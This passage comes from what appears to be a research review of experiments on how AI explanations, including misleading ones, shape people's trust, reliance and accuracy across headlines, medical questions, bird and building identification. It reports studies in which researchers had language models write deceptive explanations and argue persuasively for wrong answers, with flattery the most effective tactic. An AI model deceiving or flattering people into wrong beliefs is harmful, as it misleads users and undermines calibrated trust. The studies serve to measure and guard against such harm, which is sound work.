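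Participants' first predictions differed from SAL3's in 473 cases. The odds that they switched to SAL3's answer were 2.18 times as high with an explanation as without one (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). The estimated switching rate for a typical participant was about 56% of disagreements with an explanation and 37% without. Explanations also roughly doubled the odds of a higher final confidence rating. They raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 2.68 for the statement "I trust the system" and 1.98 for trusting SAL3 to finish the labelling alone. SAL3 was guessing and deserved no trust on these tasks, so the increase was over-trust.

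The evidence for more switching is weaker than the evidence for more trust, because its confidence interval only narrowly excludes no effect. Sadeghi and colleagues also counted all switches together, whether SAL3 was right or wrong, so their result shows a general shift towards acceptance. Participants who switched may have corrected some mistakes as well as made new ones. The experiment used only 12 different cases, and the type of explanation gave a slight clue to whether SAL3's guess was right. SAL3 was right in four of the six cases with a percentage and in two of the six with the other kind of explanation, although participants had no way of knowing this.

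People switched answers more often when they were less confident in their first one. With an explanation, the share of disagreements in which they switched rose from about 71% to about 87% among people who were not confident, from under 25% to over 50% among those who were fairly confident, and from about 10% to about 14% among those who were fully confident. The larger increase in the fairly confident group is only suggestive, because the test for whether the effect of explanations depended on confidence was not significant.

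### Checkable and uncheckable tasks

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether explanations increase trust. Sadeghi and colleagues try to reconcile them with a grid that separates cases by whether the user can easily tell a right output from a wrong one, and by whether the explanation is genuine, meaning faithful to the system's reasoning, or misleading.

| | Genuine explanation | Misleading explanation |
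|---|---|---|
| Output easy to check | Little effect on trust, or less trust if the explanation exposes an error | Users see the errors, but a persuasive explanation may soften the loss of trust |
| Output hard to check | Users lean on the explanation, and trust often rises | Users lean on the explanation, which may hide the system's errors |

A task can be hard to do but easy to check. Solving a maze takes effort, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. In chess, by contrast, a beginner struggles both to find a good move and to recognise one.

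The grid fits several earlier findings. In one study, an explanation showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and people who saw it trusted the classifier less. They could see that snow is not evidence of a wolf. In another study, participants more often said they had ignored the AI when judging whether a review was positive than when answering law school admission questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

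However, the SAL3 experiment covers only one cell of the grid, where explanations are misleading and outputs are hard to check. The evidence for the other cells comes from studies that used different systems, participants and measures of trust, so any of those differences could explain the contrast. Testing the grid would require an experiment that varied how easy the outputs are to check and kept everything else the same.

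### Deceptive explanations and bare wrong labels

The SAL3 analysis pooled right and wrong guesses, so it does not show how often the explanations led people to wrong answers. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) analysed right and wrong advice separately. In the study, 589 people in the United States made 11,780 judgements of news headlines. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only a label, such as "This is false", while the other also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early large language model. Everyone received some right labels and some wrong ones.

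To produce deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is false because..." for true headlines and "This is true because..." for false ones. They then kept the explanations that were closest to the headline and least repetitive, and checked each one for truth and logic. The regression estimates imply the following average ratings after feedback.

| Feedback | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
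|---|---|---|---|
| Right label alone | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Right label with honest explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label alone | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label with deceptive explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

With wrong labels alone, participants could barely tell true headlines from false ones. With deceptive explanations as well, they believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. The explanations moved the average rating by about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline. But the labels had already done most of the damage. Of the total fall in the difference, from 1.94 to −0.28, the explanations account for a little under a quarter. (The paper's own figures for the added effect, 0.32 and 0.72, are larger because they also include the improvement that explanations brought to right labels.)

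Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, but deceptive explanations had no detectable effect beyond that of the labels. Wrong labels alone reversed people's beliefs, with average ratings of about 3.5 for false statements and 2.4 for true ones. This may be because participants had fewer prior opinions about the trivia, so the labels swayed them easily and explanations could add little.

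The paper's title refers to a separate comparison, in which deceptive explanations moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because deceptive explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards "definitely true", but three points towards "definitely false". The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with bare labels.

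The logical validity of the explanations made some difference. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is right. Suppose a false headline says that a city has banned bicycles, and the AI system calls it true because cyclists there have caused many accidents. The explanation is invalid, because a city can have many such accidents without banning bicycles. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones (p = 0.02), and Danry and colleagues found no sign that invalid ones changed belief beyond the effect of the label alone. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. People may doubt a true claim on almost any objection but need a coherent reason to believe a false one.

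Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better at resisting deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew a topic well believed false headlines about it slightly more after reading such an explanation. People who say this may be overconfident, so the result does not show that real expertise offers no protection.

### Medical students, clinicians and lay people

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students, none of whom had begun major clinical training, to three equal groups. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no explanations, one had correct AI-generated explanations, and one had misleading explanations that often started from accurate premises but reached a wrong conclusion. Solan (2026)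 gives the main figures in a news report on the trial, *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

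Together, the first two rows show how strongly the misleading explanations steered students. Students who saw them chose the promoted wrong option in about 64% of their answers, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. The effect varied between questions. Solan reports that 82% of students chose the promoted option when the explanations were most persuasive, compared with 18% of the control group. For the less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%.

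Correct and misleading explanations both raised students' confidence by about half a point, even among students who answered wrongly. Students were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones when the explanations were correct, but this difference disappeared when the explanations were misleading, so they could no longer use their confidence to judge which answers to recheck.

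Teng and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations harm these students more than right ones help them. The size of the difference is puzzling, because if students follow whatever answer a confident explanation supports, correct explanations should have raised their scores far above 23%. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less directly to one of the options. The questions were also very hard for this group, since 21% is about what someone would score by guessing among five options.

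The trial cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations themselves. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the trial, reports that students in the control group had no AI assistance. The misleading explanations gave students both a wrong answer and reasons for it. A fourth group that saw only the wrong answers would have separated the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answers.

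An earlier study did include such a group. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and advice from an AI system that the researchers had deliberately biased in some cases. Biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when it came alone, and by 9.1 points when it came with heat maps of the chest X-ray as an explanation. The difference between the two was within chance, so the heat maps did not make the wrong advice noticeably more persuasive or easier to recognize.

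*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found weak evidence that image explanations can help. Its participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI system was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and by 0.056 without one. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and by 0.296 without one. Confidence moved further in the right direction with explanations in both cases, but the standard errors were large enough that this could be due to chance.

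Written explanations seem to have a stronger effect, at least on people without medical training. In a skin disease study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, such people judged whether a mole was cancerous. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, participants received a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heat map, or reasons written by a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the written reasons produced both the largest gain when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest loss when it was wrong, about 21%. If both figures are percentage points measured from the same starting accuracy, the written reasons help lay people on balance only if the AI is right in more than about 62% of cases.

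Physicians' accuracy remained stable even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, and Columbia DBMI reports that resistance to such advice increased with clinical experience. The comparison with lay people is imperfect because clinicians had the different and harder task of listing the diseases that might explain an image. Still, the study suggests that Teng and colleagues' results for beginners may not apply to experienced doctors.

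### How much wrong advice achieves without an explanation

In Danry and colleagues' experiment and Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong advice on its own caused most or all of the harm. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, provide a baseline because they varied access to wrong advice but not the explanation. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

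Participants without access to the model declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment, when nothing was at stake. With access, they declined between 1% and 6% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the advice filled gaps in their knowledge but also replaced right answers they would have given on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

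Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With these incentives, people with access to the model got 14% to 17% of answers right, compared with 7% to 11% without the incentives. They also asked for advice less often when they could choose whether to ask. But they still did worse than people without access to the model, who got at least 27% right. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, so the effect did not depend on people choosing to ask.

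Most of the model's answers in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment were one or two fluent sentences with invented supporting detail, so it was not quite a test of advice without explanation. One answer described a character's hair as "finger waves" and added that the style was popular in the 1930s, when the film is set. The experiment shows that wrong advice can do great harm without a deliberate attempt to justify it, but the fluent wording may have contributed. The questions also concerned minor details that few people would remember, so participants had little to weigh against the AI's answer.

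In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then received AI advice on five of them. In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the last of the five was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI always supported the wrong answer. Some students saw only a message stating that this was the correct answer, with no justification. Others exchanged messages for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for that answer as persuasively as possible.

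The bare message led 17% of students to give up a right answer they had felt sure of, and the conversation led 42% to do so. The difference may not be due to argument alone, because the conversation also took longer and allowed students to raise objections. The instructions also described the bare message as a hint from an experimental AI assistant, but the conversation partner only as "an advisor".

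The share of the harm that depends on an explanation therefore varies widely. It was small for the headlines and undetectable for the trivia, but more than half for the questions on which Jones and colleagues' students were most confident. These results may mean that a bare answer is enough to sway people who have little idea of the truth, while people who feel sure of their answer need a reason to abandon it. The SAL3 experiment partly supports this, since its explanations seemed to matter most to people who were fairly confident. The explanations had little effect on people who were fully confident, perhaps because a percentage and a list of features are much weaker than a tailored argument.

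### Fluency, checking and deference

Researchers propose three main causes of over-reliance on wrong advice that comes with an explanation. People may take fluent writing as a sign of competence. They may be unable to check the answer or the reasons given for it. Or they may defer to the AI system regardless of what it advises.

Someone who can discuss a disease in well-organised sentences has usually studied it, so fluency is a plausible sign of knowledge in people. A language model can write equally well about things it gets wrong, so the signal loses its value. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that people reported nearly equal trust in right and wrong answers when persuasive explanations supported the wrong ones. In the skin disease study, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, people often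 found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones, which suggests they were not judging the reasons by their content.

But fluency cannot fully account for these results. SAL3's explanations were mostly lists of measurements rather than eloquent prose, and people still followed them. In the headline experiment, invalid explanations for false headlines were less effective than valid ones, so some participants must have noticed whether the reasons supported the label. Simple differences in style also don't easily explain why deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues found no significant differences between the two sets in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity.

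The evidence that people follow wrong advice because they cannot check the explanation comes from differences between people and between questions. Less confident participants followed SAL3 more, and experienced physicians resisted explanations that misled lay people. Jones and colleagues found differences between questions in their first two experiments. On the first question discussed, which students had answered with high confidence, the AI persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when its claim was true and 57% when it was false. On the questions about which students were least confident, true claims were no more persuasive than false ones. In the first experiment, the AI succeeded on these questions 76% of the time with true claims and 82% with false ones, a difference within chance. Students seem to have been able to recognise a good argument only when they knew something about the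 question.

Still, people's inability to check an answer does not explain why they find it more persuasive with an explanation. Someone who cannot judge whether water is safe to drink is usually no better at judging whether its mineral content is a good reason to think so. People who lack the knowledge to judge look for something else to go on, which may be the system's fluency or reputation. What they can check also depends on what the system provides. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on errors by AI advisers, contrasts explanations with links to sources. Links make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

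Deference to the AI system is the simplest account of why wrong labels mislead people even without explanations. In the headline experiment, wrong labels had a stronger effect on participants who expressed more trust in the system, but the additional effect of deceptive explanations did not increase with trust. This suggests that people respond to the label because they trust the system, but respond to the explanation for some other reason, such as its content or style. The inference is uncertain because participants rated their trust after the task, and following the AI's advice could already have raised it.

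In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones. Students followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants who wrote their own arguments, so the gap may reflect better arguments from the AI rather than deference to it. Across the study, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and it doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes.

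### Designs that could separate the causes

An experiment can tell the three causes apart only if it keeps the wrong answer the same and changes one other thing at a time. Each cause predicts that a different change will make people follow the wrong answer less often.

| Change to the experiment | If fluency is the cause | If inability to check is the cause | If deference is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
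| Same reasons in clumsier wording | Over-reliance falls | Little change | Little change |
| Same text, plus a reference work that settles the question | Little change | Over-reliance falls | Little change |
| Same text, attributed to a person with no special knowledge | Little change | Little change | Over-reliance falls |

The predictions are less distinct in practice because the causes can combine. For example, a person may defer to an AI system because it writes well, but only when they are unable to check its answer. An experiment that made all three changes, separately and together, could measure these combinations. It would also need one group that received the wrong answer without an explanation and another that received no advice. It would have to include enough correct advice to show whether people were becoming more careful or just less willing to accept any advice.

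None of the experiments described here does all of this. The SAL3 and headline experiments add an explanation to otherwise identical advice, so they can show that explanations have an effect but not which feature of them causes it. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments and the trial with medical students compare advice with no advice, so their results are compatible with all three causes. Jones and colleagues come closest because they varied both the presence of an argument and its source, but replacing the AI with a person also changed the arguments. Giving both groups identical text and changing only the author's name would remove that problem.

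Better measurement would help as well. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. They find that nearly all studies measure reliance but few measure doubt directly. Researchers who record only reliance cannot tell someone who never doubted a fluent answer from someone who doubted it but had no means of checking it. Marcoccia and colleagues, for instance, did not record whether participants who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere. Researchers could find where the process fails by logging which sources people open and when they revise their answers. A reference work would be little use to people who never doubted the answer, because they would have no reason to open it.

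## Experiments in which right advice comes with a wrong explanation

When advice is wrong, the advice and its explanation both lead people towards the same mistake, so their effects are hard to separate. When the advice is right and only the explanation is wrong, people should accept the advice. If they do worse than others who received the same advice with a better explanation or with none, the explanation caused the difference.

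The comparison is essential because people often reject right advice anyway. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials, which is about 28% of the right advice they received. The same rejection rate in a study of wrong explanations would not, by itself, be evidence that the explanations caused the rejections.

Experiments also need a group that sees the advice without an explanation, to show whether wrong explanations lower acceptance or right ones raise it. Suppose people accept 80% of right advice when it comes alone, 90% when the explanation is right and 80% when the explanation is wrong. The gap of 10 percentage points between right and wrong explanations then comes entirely from the right ones raising acceptance.

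### The white-box paradox and the XAI halo effect

The most common names for the two errors come from Federico Cabitza's research group in Milan. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) define the white-box paradox as the case in which a convincing explanation leads a user to accept wrong advice. (A "white box" is a system whose workings are visible.) In the XAI (explainable AI) halo effect, a bad explanation makes the user distrust and reject right advice. The name comes from the halo effect in psychology, a bias in which an impression of one trait affects the judgement of another.

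The white-box paradox is the older term, which the group used in *Painting the black box white* (2022), a study of people reading electrocardiograms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, described both errors and called accepting wrong advice perhaps the worse one. Some later work uses "halo effect" more broadly than Cabitza and colleagues, whose definition keeps the two errors separate. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), the term means that users take a model to be as good or as bad as its explanation, which would make the white-box paradox one half of the halo effect.

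They also classify misleading explanations by two properties. An explanation is coherent if it supports the advice it comes with, and relevant if it helps the user interpret the case correctly. A misleading explanation lacks one or both. The table applies this classification to the hotel tool from earlier, using a fake review that the tool correctly labels as fake.

| Kind of misleading explanation | Reason shown with the label "fake" | What is wrong with it |
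|---|---|---|
| Relevant but incoherent | The text describes the room and the breakfast in detail | This is real evidence, but it suggests a genuine review |
| Coherent but irrelevant | The review appeared on a Tuesday, as fake reviews tend to | It supports the label, but the day has no bearing on the matter |
| Incoherent and irrelevant | The review appeared on a Sunday, as genuine reviews tend to | It contradicts the label and has no bearing on the matter |

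Incoherence is often easier to notice than irrelevance, because a reader can sometimes see that a reason contradicts the answer without knowing much about the subject. Two earlier experiments that Cabitza and colleagues review fit this idea. Ebermann and colleagues found that people were in a worse mood and rated the AI system lower when its explanation contradicted its decision. Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations, which look like justifications but contain no useful information, produced about as much trust as real ones.

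### Logic puzzles with false reasons

Cabitza and colleagues' experiment used explanations that were coherent but irrelevant. Twenty-two master's students in artificial intelligence worked through 19 logic puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. They entered each puzzle into what looked like ChatGPT and received an answer and explanation that the researchers had prepared. They then chose one of four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

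Thirteen of the prepared answers were right, seven with a correct explanation and six with a misleading one. The remaining six answers were wrong and had misleading explanations. All of the first nine answers were right, so that the students would learn to trust the system.

One puzzle asked which word did not belong. The system correctly picked "flowers" but wrongly explained that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers. The false reason is easy to believe because words like "rose" and "violet" can name both colours and flowers.

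On puzzles where the AI's advice was right, students were significantly more accurate when the explanation was correct than when it was misleading (p < 0.001). The difference was large, as a randomly chosen student's score with correct explanations would be higher than one with misleading explanations about 79% of the time. The AI's advice still improved students' decisions in both conditions.

Cabitza and colleagues sorted the students by their accuracy in the experiment and compared the top and bottom quarters, which would have had five or six people each. Misleading explanations seemed to hurt the weaker students more (p = 0.04). But students who were especially prone to being misled would have scored badly and so been more likely to land in the bottom quarter, so the result may partly reflect how the groups were formed.

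The main comparison also has weaknesses. The correct and misleading explanations came with different puzzles, so differences between the puzzles could account for some of the gap. Cabitza and colleagues reply that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would make their estimate too low. The order may also have mattered, because up to four of the six misleading explanations for right answers could have come after the opening run, among wrong answers that might already have shaken the students' trust. Since every answer had an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether misleading explanations did harm or correct ones helped.

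### Whether the students were wary or misled

Students' confidence fell slightly after a misleading explanation, but not significantly (p = 0.086), and Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students had not noticed anything wrong. This conclusion does not fit well with the researchers' own definition of the XAI halo effect, which is supposed to work by making people wary, because a student who suspects nothing has no reason to discard the advice. Perhaps the explanations misled the students about the puzzles without making them distrust the system.

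That account has its own difficulty, because the misleading explanations supported the right answers, and a student who believed everything on the screen would have answered correctly. Students could go wrong only by rejecting the system's answer, which they might have done because they trusted its explanation. Suppose the options in the flower puzzle were "rose", "violet", "daisy" and "flowers". A student who accepted that the other words were colours might notice that a daisy is not a colour and choose "daisy".

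The confidence ratings do not show which of the two accounts is right. With only 22 students, a non-significant fall does not show that confidence stayed the same. The students also rated their confidence in their own final answers, so someone who dismissed a silly explanation and solved the puzzle alone could still have been confident. In another analysis, Cabitza and colleagues found a significantly stronger "conservatism bias", a tendency to stick with one's initial decision, when explanations were misleading, which fits wariness better.

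If some students did reject the advice because of its explanation, that was reasonable. All seven answers with a correct explanation were right, but only six of the twelve with a misleading one were, so a bad explanation was a sign that the answer might be wrong. In a parallel study, people working without the AI got slightly more than half of the puzzles wrong, so a student who spotted a bad explanation and ignored the advice would have lost little accuracy on average.

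### Birdwatchers, photographs and text

A study of bird identification removed this link between bad explanations and bad advice. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to name the species in 12 photographs. Participants identified each bird alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's answer and explanation. Each participant saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and right or wrong explanation, so the AI was right half the time whether its explanation was right or wrong.

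About half of the participants saw a short description of the bird, for example that it had a yellow belly and a grey head. The others saw the three photographs from the AI's training data that it found most similar. A description was wrong if it did not fit the species the AI had named, and a set of photographs was wrong if at least two of the three showed other species. In one case the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but its photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

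A test before the task divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Morrison and colleagues then measured how much wrong explanations changed people's reliance, using a quantity they call Deception of Reliance. For right advice, it is:

Deception of Reliance = relative AI reliance with right explanations − relative AI reliance with wrong explanations

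When non-experts who saw photographs started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 26 percentage points less often if the explanation was wrong (a score of 0.26, p = 0.01). For experts who saw photographs, the difference was 16 points, which is weaker evidence of an effect (p = 0.10). Wrong descriptions made much less difference, with a gap of 3 points for non-experts (p = 0.68).

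The difference between photographs and descriptions may depend on how easily people could spot the errors. When the advice was right and the photographs were wrong, the three photographs showed a mixture of species 90% of the time, and a beginner can see that three birds don't match. An error in a description is harder to catch because the reader has to know what the species looks like. Many descriptions were also general enough to fit several species. Even the experts may have had trouble with them, since relative AI reliance is measured only on the birds that a participant first got wrong, which are the species that participant knew least about.

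Morrison and colleagues calculate the same score for wrong advice, using relative self-reliance. It was −0.28 for experts who saw photographs. They kept their own right answer 57% of the time when the photographs did not match the AI's wrong answer, and 29% of the time when they did. Mismatched photographs thus made the experts less willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In 100 disagreements of each kind, the mismatch would have led to 16 fewer right answers when the advice was right and 28 more when it was wrong.

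The study's overall score does not show this, because it squares the scores for right and wrong advice, adds them and takes the square root, so a benefit counts the same as a harm. By this measure, photographs deceived experts the most (0.32), followed by non-experts (0.26), while descriptions scored 0.11 and 0.06. The experts' figure is highest mainly because wrong photographs helped them resist wrong advice.

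Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Imperfections of XAI*, using a statistical model that allows for differences between individuals. Across all participants, right explanations made people more likely to accept right advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. So right explanations seem to have increased acceptance of advice in general. They did not help people tell right advice from wrong, and could not have done so in this experiment, because they came with wrong advice as often as with right advice.

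Wrong explanations could reduce non-experts' accuracy more. Working alone, they named only about 6% to 8% of the birds correctly, so nearly all of their success depended on accepting the AI's answers. With photographs, their final answers were correct for 49% of the birds when the explanations were right and 37% when they were wrong. With descriptions, the figures were 49% and 43%. Their self-reliance scores are weak evidence because they are probably based on about a dozen cases for each kind of explanation.

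Experts followed right advice less often than non-experts did, because they relied more on their own judgement. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on educational tutoring. Tutors were wrong more often than lay participants on questions the AI had answered correctly. This was true when participants saw only the AI's answer, and for two of the three kinds of explanation.

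Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some used "might be" or "appears to be", and some were neutral. The tone had no detectable effect on reliance, although 31 of the 136 participants commented that it should reflect the AI's confidence.

### Classifying buildings with and without the AI

The bird study had no group that saw advice without an explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, included one and also tested how well people did afterwards without the AI. They recruited 186 people in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, and analysed the 160 who remained after exclusions. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve in one of four conditions, then six more alone. The conditions, with 40 people in each, were no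 AI, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a right explanation, and the answer with a wrong explanation. The AI's answer was always right.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The wrong ones mentioned features that were visible to participants in the photograph but belong to a different style. An earlier, January 2025 version of the paper includes a pair of explanations for a Georgian building. The right one cites the symmetrical front, the evenly spaced sash windows and the classical columns at the door. The wrong one mentions strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which suggest Art Deco. Cabitza and colleagues would call such an explanation incoherent, but a beginner could easily miss the problem.

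| | No AI | Answer alone | Answer with right explanation | Answer with wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the AI | 54.2% | 51.7% | 58.8% | 52.1% |
| Correct during the main task | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Correct after the AI | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |
| Task load (how demanding people found the task) | 35.4% | 28.8% | 28.3% | 33.6% |
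| Trust in AI | 46.3% | 44.7% | 48.8% | 47.1% |

During the main task, people with wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people with right ones, by 6.5 points (p = 0.021). But they scored only 1.9 points lower than people who saw the answer alone, a difference well within chance. Most of the 6.5-point gap therefore reflects the higher score with right explanations. Out of 480 decisions in each group, participants departed from right advice about 67 times with wrong explanations, 58 times with no explanation and 36 times with right explanations.

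Spitzer and colleagues call their main finding a misinformation effect, a term from memory research. Elizabeth Loftus and others showed that misleading information received after an event can distort people's memory of it. Spitzer and colleagues argue that wrong explanations can similarly distort people's understanding of a task, so that they perform it worse when they have to work alone.

The classification scores give this prediction little support. After the AI was gone, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower than those who had seen right ones (p = 0.085). The earlier version of the paper treated this difference as significant, but the published version concludes that the data do not support the prediction. Of the 9.2 points, 6.7 were there before anyone had seen an explanation, because the group with right explanations happened to start out better. From their own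 starting points, people improved by 11.2 points with wrong explanations and by almost 14 with right explanations or none, and these differences were far from significant. When the AI was removed, scores fell about as much for people who had seen wrong explanations (22.7 points) as for those who had seen answers without explanations (22.5).

The written descriptions provide better evidence. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness. Its scores agreed well with those of two human coders. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than people with right explanations (p = 0.104) or without any AI (p = 0.241). So wrong explanations may have harmed people's ability to describe the styles more than their ability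 to recognise them. That would make sense if people learned to recognise the styles mainly from the photographs and their correct labels, which were the same in all three AI conditions.

### Three outcomes that look like under-reliance

In all three experiments, a wrong final answer after right advice looks the same in the data whatever its cause. The person may have decided the system was unreliable and stopped listening to it. They may still have trusted the system but become confused about the current case. Or they may have applied a false rule learned from an explanation of an earlier case. These causes should leave different traces, though.

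| Outcome | Next case, with right advice and a good explanation | Working alone afterwards | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the system | The person rejects the advice again | Little lasting effect | Falls |
| Being confused about the case | The person follows the advice as usual | Little lasting effect | Changes little |
| Learning a false rule | The person follows the advice unless it conflicts with the rule | The person makes the errors that the rule predicts | Changes little, or rises |

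None of the three experiments provides good evidence that people rejected the system. The puzzle and bird studies could hardly have detected rejection, because each participant saw both right and wrong explanations. Someone who rejected the AI would have ignored its advice whichever explanation came with it, which would have shrunk the difference between the two conditions. Spitzer and colleagues gave each person only one kind of explanation, which makes rejection easier to detect. But participants who saw wrong explanations still followed the advice in most cases, and they reported slightly more trust than people who saw no explanation. The closest evidence of rejection is Ebermann and colleagues' finding that contradictory explanations lowered people's ratings of the system.

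Confusion would explain more of the results. People found the building task more demanding with wrong explanations than with right ones or none, though Spitzer and colleagues do not report a statistical test of that difference. In the bird study, mismatched photographs gave people three more birds to tell apart. But the photographs could also have made people doubt that particular answer without doubting the AI in general, and the reliance scores cannot distinguish that doubt from confusion.

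A false rule is the hardest of the three to detect, because it can begin with a correct decision. A student who accepted both the answer and the explanation in the flower puzzle would have scored a point but learned the wrong reason for the answer. The low description scores in the building study are consistent with false rules, but also with vague or muddled answers. The pattern of mistakes in the final test would be more informative. Someone who had learned that strong vertical lines are typical of Georgian buildings should misidentify Art Deco buildings as Georgian more often than they do Art Nouveau buildings. People who were merely confused should show this tendency no more than the group who saw only the answers.

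## Trials that compare explanations with other kinds of support

Designers can't know in advance which of a system's explanations will be wrong, so they can only choose between explaining all of its advice, explaining none of it, and offering something else, such as a confidence score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, and neither gives much reason to expect a large benefit from explanations. In one, Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. The other covered 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But an average effect near zero could also mean that explanations help in some tasks and do harm in others, and individual trials suggest this.

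### Early trials

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw a formula with two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was usually more accurate than they were.

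The formula also made one kind of mistake harder to correct. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula gave estimates closer to that price than people who did not. Perhaps the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared among people who saw a note saying the apartment was unusual.

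*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared explanations with confidence scores. Participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, saw an AI system's prediction, and chose which of the two to submit. Some also saw a confidence score, which told them how often the system was right about similar people, such as 9 times out of 10. People who saw the score switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level of confidence. Bar charts showing how much each fact contributed to the prediction had no such effect, but only nine people saw them, too few to rule out a useful benefit.

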